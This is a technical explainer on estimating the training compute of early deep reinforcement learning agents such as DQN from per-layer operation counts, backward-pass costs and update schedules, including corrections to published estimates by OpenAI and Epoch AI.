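# Estimating the training compute of early deep reinforcement learning systems from operation counts

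## What is counted when an agent learns to play a game

The training compute of a machine learning system is the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Almost all of that arithmetic takes place inside a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible move. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers it multiplies by. Papers often omit the total compute, but many of them describe the network and the training schedule closely enough for an outsider to work it out by multiplying the operations in one use of the network by the number of uses.

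In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to earn more. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. The London company DeepMind built some of the best-known early systems, including agents that learned Atari video games, in 2013 and 2015, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself. Counting operations is harder for these systems than for a program that learns to label photographs, because an agent uses its network to play as well as to learn, and because it starts without a dataset whose size would determine the amount of computation.

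### The learning loop

The simplest case is the 2013 Atari agent, DQN (deep Q-network). In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The games ran in an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 console and produces 60 screen images a second. The agent received only those images, the changes in score, the signal that a game had ended and the list of legal moves. It outscored all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three.

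During training the agent repeats the same few steps millions of times:

1. It takes the last four images, reduces each to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stacks them. The stack is the current state.
2. It chooses an action. One forward pass, the computation of the network's output from one input, yields a number for every legal move, and the agent makes the move with the highest number. Some of the time it moves at random instead, so as to discover things it would otherwise never try. At the start every move is random; after the first million frames one in ten is.
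3. It stores what happened as a transition, a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Transitions go into a replay memory, which keeps the most recent million and discards older ones.
4. It draws a minibatch of 32 transitions at random from that memory. The number drawn, 32, is the batch size.
5. It updates the network. For each of the 32 transitions the program compares the network's estimate with a target, then runs a backward pass, which computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The update shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the error.

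Q-learning supplies the target in the last step. A move's Q-value is the network's estimate of how much reward will follow if the agent makes that move and then plays as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. After the move, the reward received plus the best Q-value in the next state gives a better estimate, and training moves the old estimate towards it.

In symbols, the target for a transition from state *s* to state *s′* with reward *r* is

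$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks future rewards, and the second term drops out if the game has ended. The maximum has a price. To find it the program must run the network on the next state as well as the current one, so each transition in the minibatch normally costs an extra forward pass, the target pass.

Training compute is easier to count for supervised training, the usual way to build an image classifier. People collect and label the images before training starts, and the right answer for each image never changes. The program then goes through the whole collection a set number of times, called epochs, and every pass through the network is a learning pass. The training compute is therefore the number of images times the number of epochs times the number of operations in one pass.

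Little of this applies to DQN. As Mnih and colleagues point out, its targets depend on the network's own weights, so they change as the network learns. The agent also has to generate its data by playing, which takes forward passes that do not update the network. The amount of data does not determine the amount of learning either. The published loop stores one transition per turn and draws 32, so on average each transition is used for learning 32 times. Updating the network only on every fourth turn would cut the compute used for learning to a quarter without changing how long the agent plays.

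Researchers now treat the number of updates per stored transition as adjustable. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) varied it in newer relatives of DQN. With more updates, an agent needed less play to reach a given score, but over most of the range it needed more total compute. Two agents with equal scores or equal hours of play can therefore have used very different amounts of compute, so the number of updates has to come from the training schedule.

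### Where the method comes from

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez set out the counting method in OpenAI's post *AI and compute* (16 May 2018). They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and had increased more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero.

Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications per training example and multiplied by the number of passes. Otherwise they used the number of chips and the training time, and assumed the chips ran at a fraction of their peak speed, usually a third. When possible, they checked one method against the other on the same system, and in most cases they also asked the papers' authors to confirm the result. For some systems they published only an operation count, which for DQN was about 2.3 × 10¹⁵.

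Amodei and Hernandez aimed for their figures to be correct "within a factor 2-3". That is accurate enough for a trend that spans more than five powers of ten, but it gives less assurance about any single entry. It was a goal for the whole list, and nobody measured the error for DQN or any other system. When OpenAI later extended the list back to 1959, its stated goal for the older systems was accuracy within an order of magnitude.

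Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) adopted the method in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* and enlarged the sample from 15 systems to 123. They credit Amodei and Hernandez with introducing both ways of estimating compute, but found that training compute doubled more slowly, about every six months from 2010 to 2022. The trend has therefore proved more sensitive to the choice of systems than to a factor-of-two change in the estimate for any one of them.

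Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, continues this work in a public database. Epoch AI's *Estimation* recommends counting operations whenever the details exist, because estimates from hardware usually require an assumption about utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. The database's best grade, "Confident", means a 90 per cent interval that extends a factor of three either way, which is close to what OpenAI aimed for in 2018.

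### Units

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or one multiplication. OpenAI and Epoch AI count each operation equally, regardless of how many digits the numbers have. FLOP measures the amount of work, while speed is measured in FLOP per second, which manufacturers write as FLOP/s or, confusingly, FLOPS.

Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiply-adds, in which the computer multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running sum. Each connection that passes a signal requires one multiply-add, which counts as 2 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers, the software tools that count operations automatically, record a multiply-add as one operation, since modern chips perform it as a single instruction. Counting it as 2 makes totals comparable with chip specifications, which usually do the same.

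Large totals are easier to express in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work done by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day. Like the kilowatt-hour, it multiplies a rate by a time to get an amount. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the unit equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this value, while OpenAI rounds it to about 10²⁰, which is 16 per cent too high. The difference hardly matters on a chart, but mixing the two values makes a careful recalculation inconsistent.

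The notation in OpenAI's 2018 appendix is easy to misread. "PF" normally means an amount there, 10¹⁵ operations, as in the DQN total of 2.3 PF. But the hardware estimate for AlexNet uses "PF" first for the speed of a graphics card, 1.58 × 10⁻³ PF, and then for the total for the run, 500 PF. The line omits the factor of 86,400 seconds per day needed to get from the speed to the total. Similarly, "GFLOPS" and "MFLOPs" stand for billions and millions of multiply-adds in the operation counts for AlexNet and DQN, while "TFLOPS" in the hardware estimates is the speed of a chip.

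The AlexNet count shows how multiply-adds can be mistaken for FLOP. It gives the compute for one image as "0.75 GFLOPS" and then multiplies by 2 to convert multiply-adds to FLOP. A reader who assumes the 0.75 billion is already in FLOP and leaves out the 2 gets half the right total, while one who looks up a figure in FLOP elsewhere and keeps the 2 gets double. Either mistake takes up most of the method's error margin, which is a factor of 2 to 3.

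### The formula

For supervised training, Epoch AI multiplies the FLOP in one forward pass by 3, then by the number of examples and the number of epochs. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and a backward pass that takes about twice as many FLOP. Kaplan and colleagues use the same method for language models, writing training compute as *C* ≈ 6*NBS*, where *N* is the number of weights, *B* the batch size and *S* the number of updates. The 6 is this factor of 3 multiplied by 2, because each weight in these models takes part in roughly one multiply-add per token (a word or piece of a word) in the forward pass, and a multiply-add is 2 FLOP.

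An agent needs a more flexible multiplier and one further term:

total = (FLOP per forward pass) × (forward equivalents per transition) × (batch size) × (number of updates) + (FLOP spent choosing actions)

or, in symbols,

$$C = F \times k \times B \times U + A$$

*F* comes from the dimensions of the network's layers. The number of weights isn't enough to estimate it in an Atari agent, because the layers that process images apply the same small set of weights at many places on the screen, and each application adds more operations.

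*k* is the total computation done on one transition during an update, measured in forward passes. Supervised training has *k* = 3, and Q-learning adds the target pass. Rybkin and colleagues estimate the compute of their agents as 10 × *N* × batch size × number of updates, whereas the language-model formula uses a factor of 6 instead of 10. A forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight, so their factor of 10 corresponds to *k* = 5. They attribute the larger factor to the additional forward passes that this kind of learning requires.

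The paper usually gives *B*. *U* can be harder to find, since authors tend to report the length of training in whatever unit suits them. Mnih and colleagues report 10 million frames, which is not the same as the number of updates.

*A* covers the forward passes that the agent makes in order to play. For DQN, acting adds only about one per cent to the computation, because each turn of the loop needs at most one forward pass to choose a move, while the update processes 32 transitions, each requiring the equivalent of at least three forward passes. *RLx2* (2022), which presents a method for training agents with most of their connections removed, omits acting from its operation counts for the same reason. The formula leaves out the emulator's own arithmetic, which is safe for DQN because an emulator step takes much less computation than choosing an action.

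The last term grows when a system learns less often from each piece of experience. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman, Chan and colleagues (2019) used some machines to play the game and others to learn from the results. They aimed to use each sample about once, whereas DQN uses it 32 times. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts compute for language models in the same two parts as the formula above, 2*ND* for generating text and 6*ND* for updates, where *D* is the number of tokens. If the model learns once from everything it generates, generating the text takes a quarter of the compute. AlphaGo Zero runs its network on many possible continuations before each move, so *A* is larger than everything else combined.

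## Counting the operations in one forward pass

The first factor in the formula, *F*, is the number of arithmetic operations in one forward pass. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so *F* is the sum of the operations in every layer. DeepMind's early Atari agents use only two kinds of layer.

In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Each input-output pair has its own weight and needs one multiply-add, so the number of multiply-adds is the number of inputs times the number of outputs. A layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs needs 1,000 multiply-adds.

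Convolutional layers process images, using small grids of weights known as filters. The program lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel in the patch by the weight that falls on it, and adds up the products to get a single output number. Then it moves the filter along by a fixed number of pixels, the stride, and repeats the sum with the same weights until it has covered the whole image. Each filter produces its own grid of outputs. An image can also have several channels (a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue), and a filter has a separate grid of weights for each channel. The cost is

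$$\text{multiply-adds} = H' \times W' \times D \times K^2 \times C$$

where *H′* and *W′* are the height and width of the output grid, *D* is the number of filters, *K* is the side of a square filter and *C* is the number of input channels. The first three factors give the number of outputs, and *K*²*C* is the number of multiply-adds needed for each of them.

The size of the output grid depends on the input size *H*, the filter size and the stride *S*:

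$$H' = \frac{H - K}{S} + 1$$

If the division leaves a remainder, the result is rounded down. The 1 counts the filter's starting position, before it has moved. On an image 84 pixels wide, an 8-pixel filter with a stride of 4 can start at pixel 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 76, which makes 19 moves and therefore 20 positions.

### The 2013 Atari network

Mnih and colleagues give every size that these formulas need. The input, the stack of four grey 84 × 84 images, has four channels. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 × 8 with a stride of 4, and each filter produces a 20 × 20 grid:

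20 × 20 × 16 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 1,638,400 multiply-adds

Every filter adds its products across all four images, so the original channels disappear here. The second layer's input has 16 channels instead, one for each filter in the first. This layer has 32 filters of 4 × 4 with a stride of 2, and its output grid has a side of (20 − 4)/2 + 1 = 9:

9 × 9 × 32 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 663,552 multiply-adds

The third layer is fully connected. It has 256 units, each of which draws on all 9 × 9 × 32 = 2,592 outputs of the second layer:

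2,592 × 256 = 663,552 multiply-adds

The second and third layers need the same number of multiply-adds by coincidence, because each output of the second layer takes 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 multiply-adds to compute and then feeds all 256 units of the third layer. The output layer is fully connected, with one output per legal move. The seven games had between 4 and 18 legal moves, so this layer needs between 1,024 and 4,608 multiply-adds.

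| Layer | Output | Weights | Uses of each weight | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 16 filters | 20 × 20 × 16 | 4,096 | 400 | 1,638,400 |
| Convolution, 32 filters | 9 × 9 × 32 | 8,192 | 81 | 663,552 |
| Fully connected | 256 | 663,552 | 1 | 663,552 |
| Output | 4 to 18 | 1,024 to 4,608 | 1 | 1,024 to 4,608 |
| Total | | 676,864 to 680,448 | | 2,966,528 to 2,970,112 |

The total is about 2.97 million multiply-adds, so *F* is about 5.9 million FLOP. The same two formulas apply to the larger network of the 2015 agent.

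These numbers assume that the network uses no padding, which is a border of zeros around a layer's input that lets the filters extend past the edge and enlarges the output grid. Mnih and colleagues mention no padding, and they probably used none, because both divisions come out exact without it (76/4 = 19 and 16/2 = 8). If they had padded the inputs enough to get 21 × 21 and 11 × 11 grids, a common default in later software, the total would be 3.79 million, or 28 per cent more.

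The number of legal moves barely affects the number of multiply-adds in DQN because the network outputs a Q-value for every move in one forward pass. Going from 4 moves to 18 adds only 0.12 per cent. Some earlier Q-learning programs fed the state and one candidate move into the network and got back a single Q-value. As Mnih and colleagues point out, that design needs a separate forward pass for every move. With 18 moves, a network of this size would need about 53 million multiply-adds to compare them all.

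### Three channels or four

OpenAI's 2018 count for the same network is 2.55 million multiply-adds. It treats the input as 84 × 84 × 3, but the agent's input has four channels. Using three lowers the first layer's count from 1.64 million to 1.23 million and makes the total about 14 per cent too low. The counts for the next two layers match those above, and OpenAI omits the tiny output layer. OpenAI does not explain why it used three channels. The number may come from colour photographs, which have three channels, but that is a guess.

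The total for learning is proportional to *F*, so the error changes it by the same percentage. OpenAI's other factors are 5 million updates, a batch size of 32, 2 FLOP per multiply-add, and 3 to allow for the backward pass. The product is 2.85 × 10¹⁵ FLOP with four channels and 2.45 × 10¹⁵ with three. OpenAI printed 2.3 × 10¹⁵, although its own working, which rounds the multiply-adds down to 2.5 million, gives 2.4 × 10¹⁵. Together the two errors put the printed total 19 per cent below the four-channel figure, which is well within the accuracy that OpenAI aimed for.

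A 2026 listing by Epoch AI gives 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for DQN. This matches the four-channel result, but it is only weak evidence that somebody corrected the channel count, because the listing shows no working and other assumptions lead to the same rounded figure. For example, using three channels and adding one pixel of padding around the second layer's input would make that layer's grid 10 × 10 and give 2.75 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

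### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

Papers often report the number of weights, or parameters, in a network but not the number of operations. Doubling the parameter count gives a good estimate of the FLOP in one pass through a fully connected layer, which uses each weight once. The same estimate can be far too low for a convolutional layer, which reuses its weights across the image.

DQN's parameter count is a poor guide to its operation count because convolutional layers reuse their weights. The second and third layers each need 663,552 multiply-adds, but the second, which is convolutional, has 8,192 weights, while the third, which is fully connected, has 663,552. The convolutional layer uses each weight 81 times, once for each position in its 9 × 9 output grid. The first layer, also convolutional, accounts for 55 per cent of the network's operations but only 0.6 per cent of its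 weights. Multiplying the network's total number of weights by two gives about 1.4 million FLOP, less than a quarter of the true figure. Applying the parameter-count shortcut for language models would underestimate DQN's training compute by the same factor.

The parameter count also does not reflect some design changes that greatly affect the number of operations. Reducing the first layer's stride from 4 to 2 would leave its 4,096 weights unchanged, but each filter would be applied at 39 × 39 positions instead of 20 × 20, so the layer would need nearly four times as many operations.

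Epoch AI's guide to estimating training compute recommends counting connections instead and estimating the FLOP in a forward pass as roughly twice that number. A connection is one use of one weight, so a filter weight applied at 400 positions counts as 400 connections. This rule works for both kinds of layer, and the last column of the table above uses it.

### Catching a wrong formula

The convolution formula has enough factors that it is easy to lose one. The documentation for Epoch AI's database gives the cost of a convolutional layer, in FLOP, as

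$$\frac{2 \times H^2 \times W^2 \times C \times D}{S^2}$$

where *H* and *W* are the height and width of the input. The filter size *K* is missing. The table in Epoch AI's older guide has it, in the correct approximation 2*K*²*CHWD*/*S*². For DQN's first layer, the formula in the documentation gives 398 million FLOP, while the layer really needs 3.28 million. That is an overestimate of about 120 times, far larger than the disagreement over channels.

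A reader could notice the problem without knowing the right formula. An 8 × 8 filter should take more operations than a 1 × 1 filter, but this formula gives the same count for both. Doubling the height and width of an image should roughly quadruple the count, since there are about four times as many patches to process, but the formula multiplies it by 16.

Counting connections shows more clearly that the documentation's formula overestimates the cost of DQN's first layer. The layer has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs and 20 × 20 × 16 = 6,400 outputs. If every output drew on every input, the layer would need 361 million FLOP. The formula gives more than that, although each output draws on only 256 inputs. The formula in effect calculates the cost of a fully connected layer, because *HWC* is the number of inputs and *HWD*/*S*² is approximately the number of outputs.

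The same mistake appears in a worked example in Epoch AI's guide, where it changes the conclusion, although the table on the same page is correct. The example is a network that processes sequences of images, each 400 × 400 pixels with five channels. A convolutional layer with 16 filters of 5 × 5 and a stride of 2 feeds an LSTM, a type of layer that carries information from one image to the next. The example gives the convolution 1.024 × 10¹² FLOP per image, but the guide's table gives 1.6 × 10⁸, which is 6,400 times less. The LSTM needs about 1.3 × 10⁹ FLOP, roughly eight times the correct figure for the convolution. The example omits the LSTM because it looks negligible next to the inflated figure. Correcting the filter size and including the LSTM reduces the training total from 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10¹⁶, a factor of 700.

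Even the correct version in the table approximates the width and height of the output grid as the input size divided by the stride. For DQN's first layer, this gives 21 × 21 positions instead of 20 × 20, making the operation count 10 per cent too high. The guide also gives an exact formula for the grid, but puts the 1 inside the division, which gives (84 − 8 + 1)/4 = 19.25. Rounding up gives the correct 20, but the usual practice with the standard formula is to round down, which gives 19 here.

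### What the count leaves out

Besides the multiply-adds, each unit adds a constant called a bias, and the units in the first three layers then apply a rectifier, which replaces a negative result with zero. In Epoch AI's table, each bias and each rectifier counts as one operation. DQN's first three layers have 6,400 + 2,592 + 256 = 9,248 outputs, so these steps add about 18,500 operations, or 0.3 per cent of the forward pass. Strictly, this is an overcount. Summing 256 products, for example, takes only 255 additions, so a count of 2 FLOP per multiply-add already includes the bias addition.

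Preparing the images takes more computation. The emulator produces colour frames of 210 × 160 pixels. The program converts each to grey, shrinks it to 110 × 84 and crops it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. The crop was necessary only because the convolution code required square inputs. Mnih and colleagues do not say how they did the conversion or the shrinking. If each grey pixel is a weighted sum of three colours, and each pixel of the smaller image blends four neighbours, preparation takes about 240,000 operations per frame, or 4 per cent of a forward pass. But the program needs to do this only once for each new frame it stores, while every update runs the network on 32 transitions. Image preparation is therefore well under a tenth of one per cent of all the computation in one turn of the learning loop.

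Preprocessing the frames saves far more arithmetic than it uses. Four unprocessed colour frames would have twelve channels, and the same filters and strides would then need about 31.5 million multiply-adds per pass, more than ten times as many as the preprocessed input needs. Anyone counting operations must therefore use the size of the image that enters the network, not the size of the screen.

### Counting by software

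Software can also count the operations. For some of the older systems on its list, OpenAI rebuilt the models in code and had a program count their operations. Marius Hobbhahn tested several such counters on 13 image classifiers, including AlexNet and several versions of ResNet, a later and much deeper design. For a single forward pass, four of the tools gave closely matching results after he adjusted for a difference in units. Three of them (fvcore, ptflops and pthflops) count a multiply-add as one operation, while the profiler built into PyTorch, a programming framework, counts it as two. For DQN, the first convention would give about 2.97 million operations and the second about 5.93 million.

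A fifth tool, which used NVIDIA's profiling software, was less reliable. Hobbhahn found that it sometimes recorded zero for an operation that had taken place, and sometimes counted one operation repeatedly, in one case 16 times. He noticed the problem partly by changing the batch size. A batch of 64 images should take 64 times as many operations as one image, but for some networks the tool's counts did not scale that way.

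Calculating the operations in one convolutional layer by hand is enough to show which convention a counting tool follows, and often exposes missing or repeated operations. But no tool can detect a mistake in the description of the network. If the user mistakenly enters DQN's input as 84 × 84 × 3, even an accurate tool will return the wrong count, about 2.56 million multiply-adds.

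## From one forward pass to one update

A forward pass of the 2013 Atari network takes about 2.97 million multiply-adds and doesn't change the weights. To learn from a stored transition, the program also has to compute a target and run a backward pass. The factor *k* in the formula is the total compute for this work in forward equivalents, or multiples of the compute for one forward pass. OpenAI used a *k* of 3 for DQN, the usual value for supervised training, but a layer-by-layer count gives 3.45.

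### Why a backward pass costs about two forward passes

The backward pass starts at the output, where the program compares the network's estimate with the target, and works back towards the input one layer at a time. When the program reaches a layer, it has already calculated how the error would change if each of that layer's outputs changed slightly. From this it calculates two sets of gradients. The weight gradients give the effect of each weight on the error, and the program needs them to adjust the weights. The input gradients give the effect of each input on the error. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer before, so the program needs their gradients to continue backwards.

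Each set costs as much as the forward pass through the layer. Suppose that a weight *w* connects an input *x* to an output *y*, and that δ is the rate at which the error changes with *y*. The connection takes part in three calculations:

- In the forward pass, the program adds *w* × *x* to the running sum for *y*.
- For the weight gradient, it adds *x* × δ to the running sum for *w*.
- For the input gradient, it adds *w* × δ to the running sum for *x*.

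Each connection takes one multiply-add in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 2 and 4 FLOP respectively. In a lecture on training large models, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) explain the 6 in the language-model formula the same way, by following one parameter through the forward pass and both halves of the backward pass.

The argument also holds for convolutional layers if we count connections rather than weights. DQN's second layer has 8,192 weights and uses each one at 81 positions. The gradient for each weight is a sum over all 81 positions, so computing the weight gradients takes 8,192 × 81 = 663,552 multiply-adds, the same as the layer's forward pass. Computing the input gradients takes another 663,552.

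Some backward passes need only one of the two sets of gradients. The agent in *Refinement-Based Flow Policy Optimization* (2026) improves each proposed action in six small steps, using the gradient of the estimated reward with respect to the action. These steps don't change the weights, so they need input gradients but not weight gradients. The paper counts the compute for each of these backward passes as equal to one forward pass, and for an ordinary backward pass as equal to two.

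### The first layer

The inputs to DQN's first layer are screen pixels. The program cannot adjust them and has no earlier layer to pass gradients to, so it can skip computing the input gradients for this layer. The backward pass through the layer then takes as many operations as the forward pass.

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla analysed the exception for Epoch AI. They concluded that the ratio of backward to forward FLOP can lie anywhere between 1:1 and 3:1. It is close to 1:1 when the first layer accounts for nearly all the computation. It approaches 3:1 only in fully connected networks with very small batches, because Hobbhahn and Sevilla count the weight update as part of the backward pass. The ratio is near 2:1 for deep networks with large batches, which are the usual case.

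Hobbhahn then measured the ratio with NVIDIA's pyprof profiler, using small networks chosen to produce extreme values. One had 150,528 inputs feeding 4,096 units, which put 99.9 per cent of its weights in the first layer, and its ratio fell to 1:1 as the batch grew. Another had a single input, so its first layer needed almost no computation, and its ratio fell from 3:1 for small batches to 2:1 for large ones. In a convolutional network, the ratio began well below 2:1 and approached it as Hobbhahn added layers.

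These measurements are a weaker check than they look. The profiler miscounts some operations, so Hobbhahn and Sevilla corrected its figures by hand, and they say they cannot rule out a mistake. Even after the corrections, some versions of ResNet diverged from the 2:1 ratio. But the rule doesn't depend on these measurements, because it follows from the arithmetic of a single connection.

Hobbhahn and Sevilla expect the first layer to have little effect on the ratio of backward to forward operations in most image networks, which have many layers. DQN has only four, and the first accounts for 55 per cent of the operations in the forward pass. If *f* is that share, the backward pass takes 2 − *f* times as many operations as the forward pass, which for DQN is 1.45 times as many.

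Mnih and colleagues do not report whether their 2013 program skipped the unneeded gradients. Current programming frameworks skip them by default, and a programmer writing for speed in 2013 had good reason to do the same. If the program did calculate them, the backward pass took as many operations as two forward passes.

### The target pass

The target pass, an extra forward pass on the next state, has no equivalent in supervised training. In Mnih and colleagues' published algorithm, the program runs this pass with the current weights each time it draws a transition from memory.

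The program cannot skip this pass by reusing an old result. It may well have run the network on the same state before to choose a move, but it has changed the weights many times since then, so the old Q-values are out of date.

The target pass does not need a backward pass, because the program treats the target as a fixed number when calculating gradients, even though it depends on the weights. The program differentiates only the estimate for the current state.

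DeepMind's 2015 agent took its targets from a separate target network. As *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains, the program never trains this network directly. Instead, it periodically copies the main network's weights into the target network and holds them fixed between copies. Copying requires no arithmetic, and computing the target still takes one forward pass through a network of the same size, so the target network leaves *k* unchanged.

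Transitions that end a game need no target pass, but skipping it saves almost no compute because each game contains only one such transition. Programs that process a whole minibatch together often run the pass for these transitions anyway and discard the result.

### The cost of one update

The table gives the number of multiply-adds needed to learn from one transition in a game with four legal moves.

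| Layer | Forward, current state | Forward, next state | Weight gradients | Input gradients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 16 filters | 1,638,400 | 1,638,400 | 1,638,400 | 0 | 4,915,200 |
| Convolution, 32 filters | 663,552 | 663,552 | 663,552 | 663,552 | 2,654,208 |
| Fully connected | 663,552 | 663,552 | 663,552 | 663,552 | 2,654,208 |
| Output | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
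| Total | 2,966,528 | 2,966,528 | 2,966,528 | 1,328,128 | 10,227,712 |

The total is 10.2 million multiply-adds, or 20.5 million FLOP. Dividing by the cost of a forward pass gives *k* = 3.45. For any network trained in this way,

$$k = 1 + 1 + (2 - f) = 4 - f$$

with one forward pass for the current state, one for the next state, and a backward pass.

OpenAI's factor of 3 leaves out the target pass, which makes it too low by 1, and includes input gradients for the first layer, which makes it too high by 0.55. These errors partly cancel, so the factor is only 13 per cent too low. Correcting just one of them would make the estimate worse. Adding the target pass alone gives 4, or 16 per cent too high, and removing the first layer's input gradients alone gives 2.45, or 29 per cent too low. But if the 2013 program did calculate those gradients, the correct factor is 4, and 3 is 25 per cent too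 low.

With a batch size of 32, one update takes 327 million multiply-adds, or about 0.65 billion FLOP. Multiplying the forward-pass compute by 3 instead would give 0.57 billion. If OpenAI's figure of 5 million updates is right, learning took 3.27 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. OpenAI's published total, 2.3 × 10¹⁵, is 30 per cent lower.

The table slightly overstates the work in the output layer. Each transition records only one move, so the gradients for the other moves' Q-values are zero. Even with 18 moves, leaving out these zeros would reduce the total by less than 0.1 per cent. The remaining steps, such as finding the largest Q-value, multiplying it by γ and adding the reward, take a few dozen operations per transition.

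### Changing the weights

Once it has the gradients, the program still has to change the weights. The rule for doing so is called the optimiser. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent, multiplies each gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. DQN used RMSProp, which also keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and takes smaller steps where recent gradients have been large. The 2013 paper does not print the formula, but Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard version:

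$$g \leftarrow \alpha g + (1 - \alpha)\,\Delta\theta^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \frac{\Delta\theta}{\sqrt{g + \epsilon}}$$

Here θ is one of the network's weights, Δθ is its gradient, *g* is the running average, η is the learning rate, and α and ε are constants. Updating *g* takes three multiplications and an addition. Updating the weight takes an addition, a square root, a multiplication, a division and a subtraction. Counting each as one operation gives 9 FLOP per weight.

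The network has about 677,000 weights and biases, so RMSProp needs about 6.1 million FLOP per update. That is 0.9 per cent of the 0.65 billion FLOP needed for the forward and backward passes, which is small enough to leave out.

The optimiser runs once per update, however many transitions the minibatch contains. With a batch size of one, the passes would take 20.5 million FLOP and RMSProp would add 6.1 million, or 30 per cent. The choice of optimiser would also matter more. Hobbhahn and Sevilla estimate that stochastic gradient descent takes 2 FLOP per weight and Adam, a popular later optimiser, about 18. For DQN with a batch of 32, stochastic gradient descent would add 0.2 per cent and Adam 1.9 per cent. With a batch of one, they would add 7 and 60 per cent.

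This differs from Hobbhahn and Sevilla's finding for their convolutional network, where updating the weights took negligible compute at every batch size. Their network had only 640 weights in its fully connected layer. DQN has 98 per cent of its weights in one fully connected layer, which uses each weight once per pass, so it has many weights to update relative to the arithmetic in a pass.

A compiler can estimate the FLOPs in a complete update. *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) compares training methods using these estimates, which cover the forward and backward passes, the optimiser and the changes to the target network. The compiler estimates FLOPs after simplifying the program, so its figure can be lower than a count made from the equations. One of the methods compared had a low FLOP count because it compiled efficiently,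 yet took a long time to run.

### How other methods change the factor

Later agents differ from DQN mainly in how they compute their targets. Double DQN addresses the problem that the maximum of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. The effect can be large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) gives a simple case in which all *m* moves are equally good and the errors in their Q-values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The maximum is then too high by (*m* − 1)/(*m* + 1) on average, which is 0.6 with 4 moves and 0.89 with 18.

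Double DQN therefore uses one network to choose the move and another to value it:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \operatorname*{argmax}_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

The main network, with weights θ, picks the best move in the next state, and the target network, with weights θ⁻, supplies the Q-value for that move. Both networks must process the next state, so each transition needs one more forward pass than in DQN. *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) describes making this change to an existing DQN program. The new code first runs a forward pass on the main network, then uses the chosen move to look up a value in the target network's output.

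On the 2013 network, the extra pass would raise *k* from 3.45 to 4.45, or 29 per cent more computation per update. Van Hasselt and colleagues write of "minimal computational overhead", which is fair in that Double DQN needs no additional networks or parameters, but the extra arithmetic is not negligible. With DQN's settings and the same number of frames, Double DQN raised the median score on 49 games from 93.5 to 114.7 per cent of the human level, but it used more compute.

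Other methods need fewer target passes than DQN. A3C, the main method in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is an actor-critic whose network has one set of outputs for choosing moves (the actor) and another output that estimates future reward (the critic). The agent plays up to five moves and then learns from all of them together. It runs the network once on the state it has reached to estimate the reward still to come, then works backwards, adding the rewards it received. A full segment of five transitions therefore needs one target pass, or 0.2 per transition. The paper's experiments on a subset of Atari games used the 2013 network with different outputs, for which *k* is about 2.65.

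The saving comes from the five-step targets, not the actor-critic design. In the same paper, five-step Q-learning also needs one target pass per segment, while one-step Q-learning needs one per transition. In some simulated robotics tasks, the actor-critic learned from whole episodes without estimating later reward, so it needed no target passes.

| Method, on the 2013 network | Forward, current state | Forward, next state | Backward | *k* |
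|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 1 | 0 | 1.45 | 2.45 |
| A3C, five-step segments | 1 | 0.2 | 1.45 | 2.65 |
| DQN | 1 | 1 | 1.45 | 3.45 |
| Double DQN | 1 | 2 | 1.45 | 4.45 |

Actor-critics that learn from a replay memory usually need next-state passes for every transition. Rybkin and colleagues studied agents of this kind, which explains their *k* of 5. The actor chooses an action for the next state, a target copy of the critic estimates the value of that action, and the critic estimates the value of the action stored in memory. These are three forward passes, and the backward pass counts as two more.

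Their figure leaves out the compute for training the actor, which they put at two forward and two backward passes, equivalent to another 6 forward passes. They justify this by assuming that the critic is updated more often than the actor, which is updated once for each new piece of data. With eight critic updates per piece of data, the omitted compute is 13 per cent of the learning compute. With only one, it is 6 of the 11 forward-pass equivalents, or more than half.

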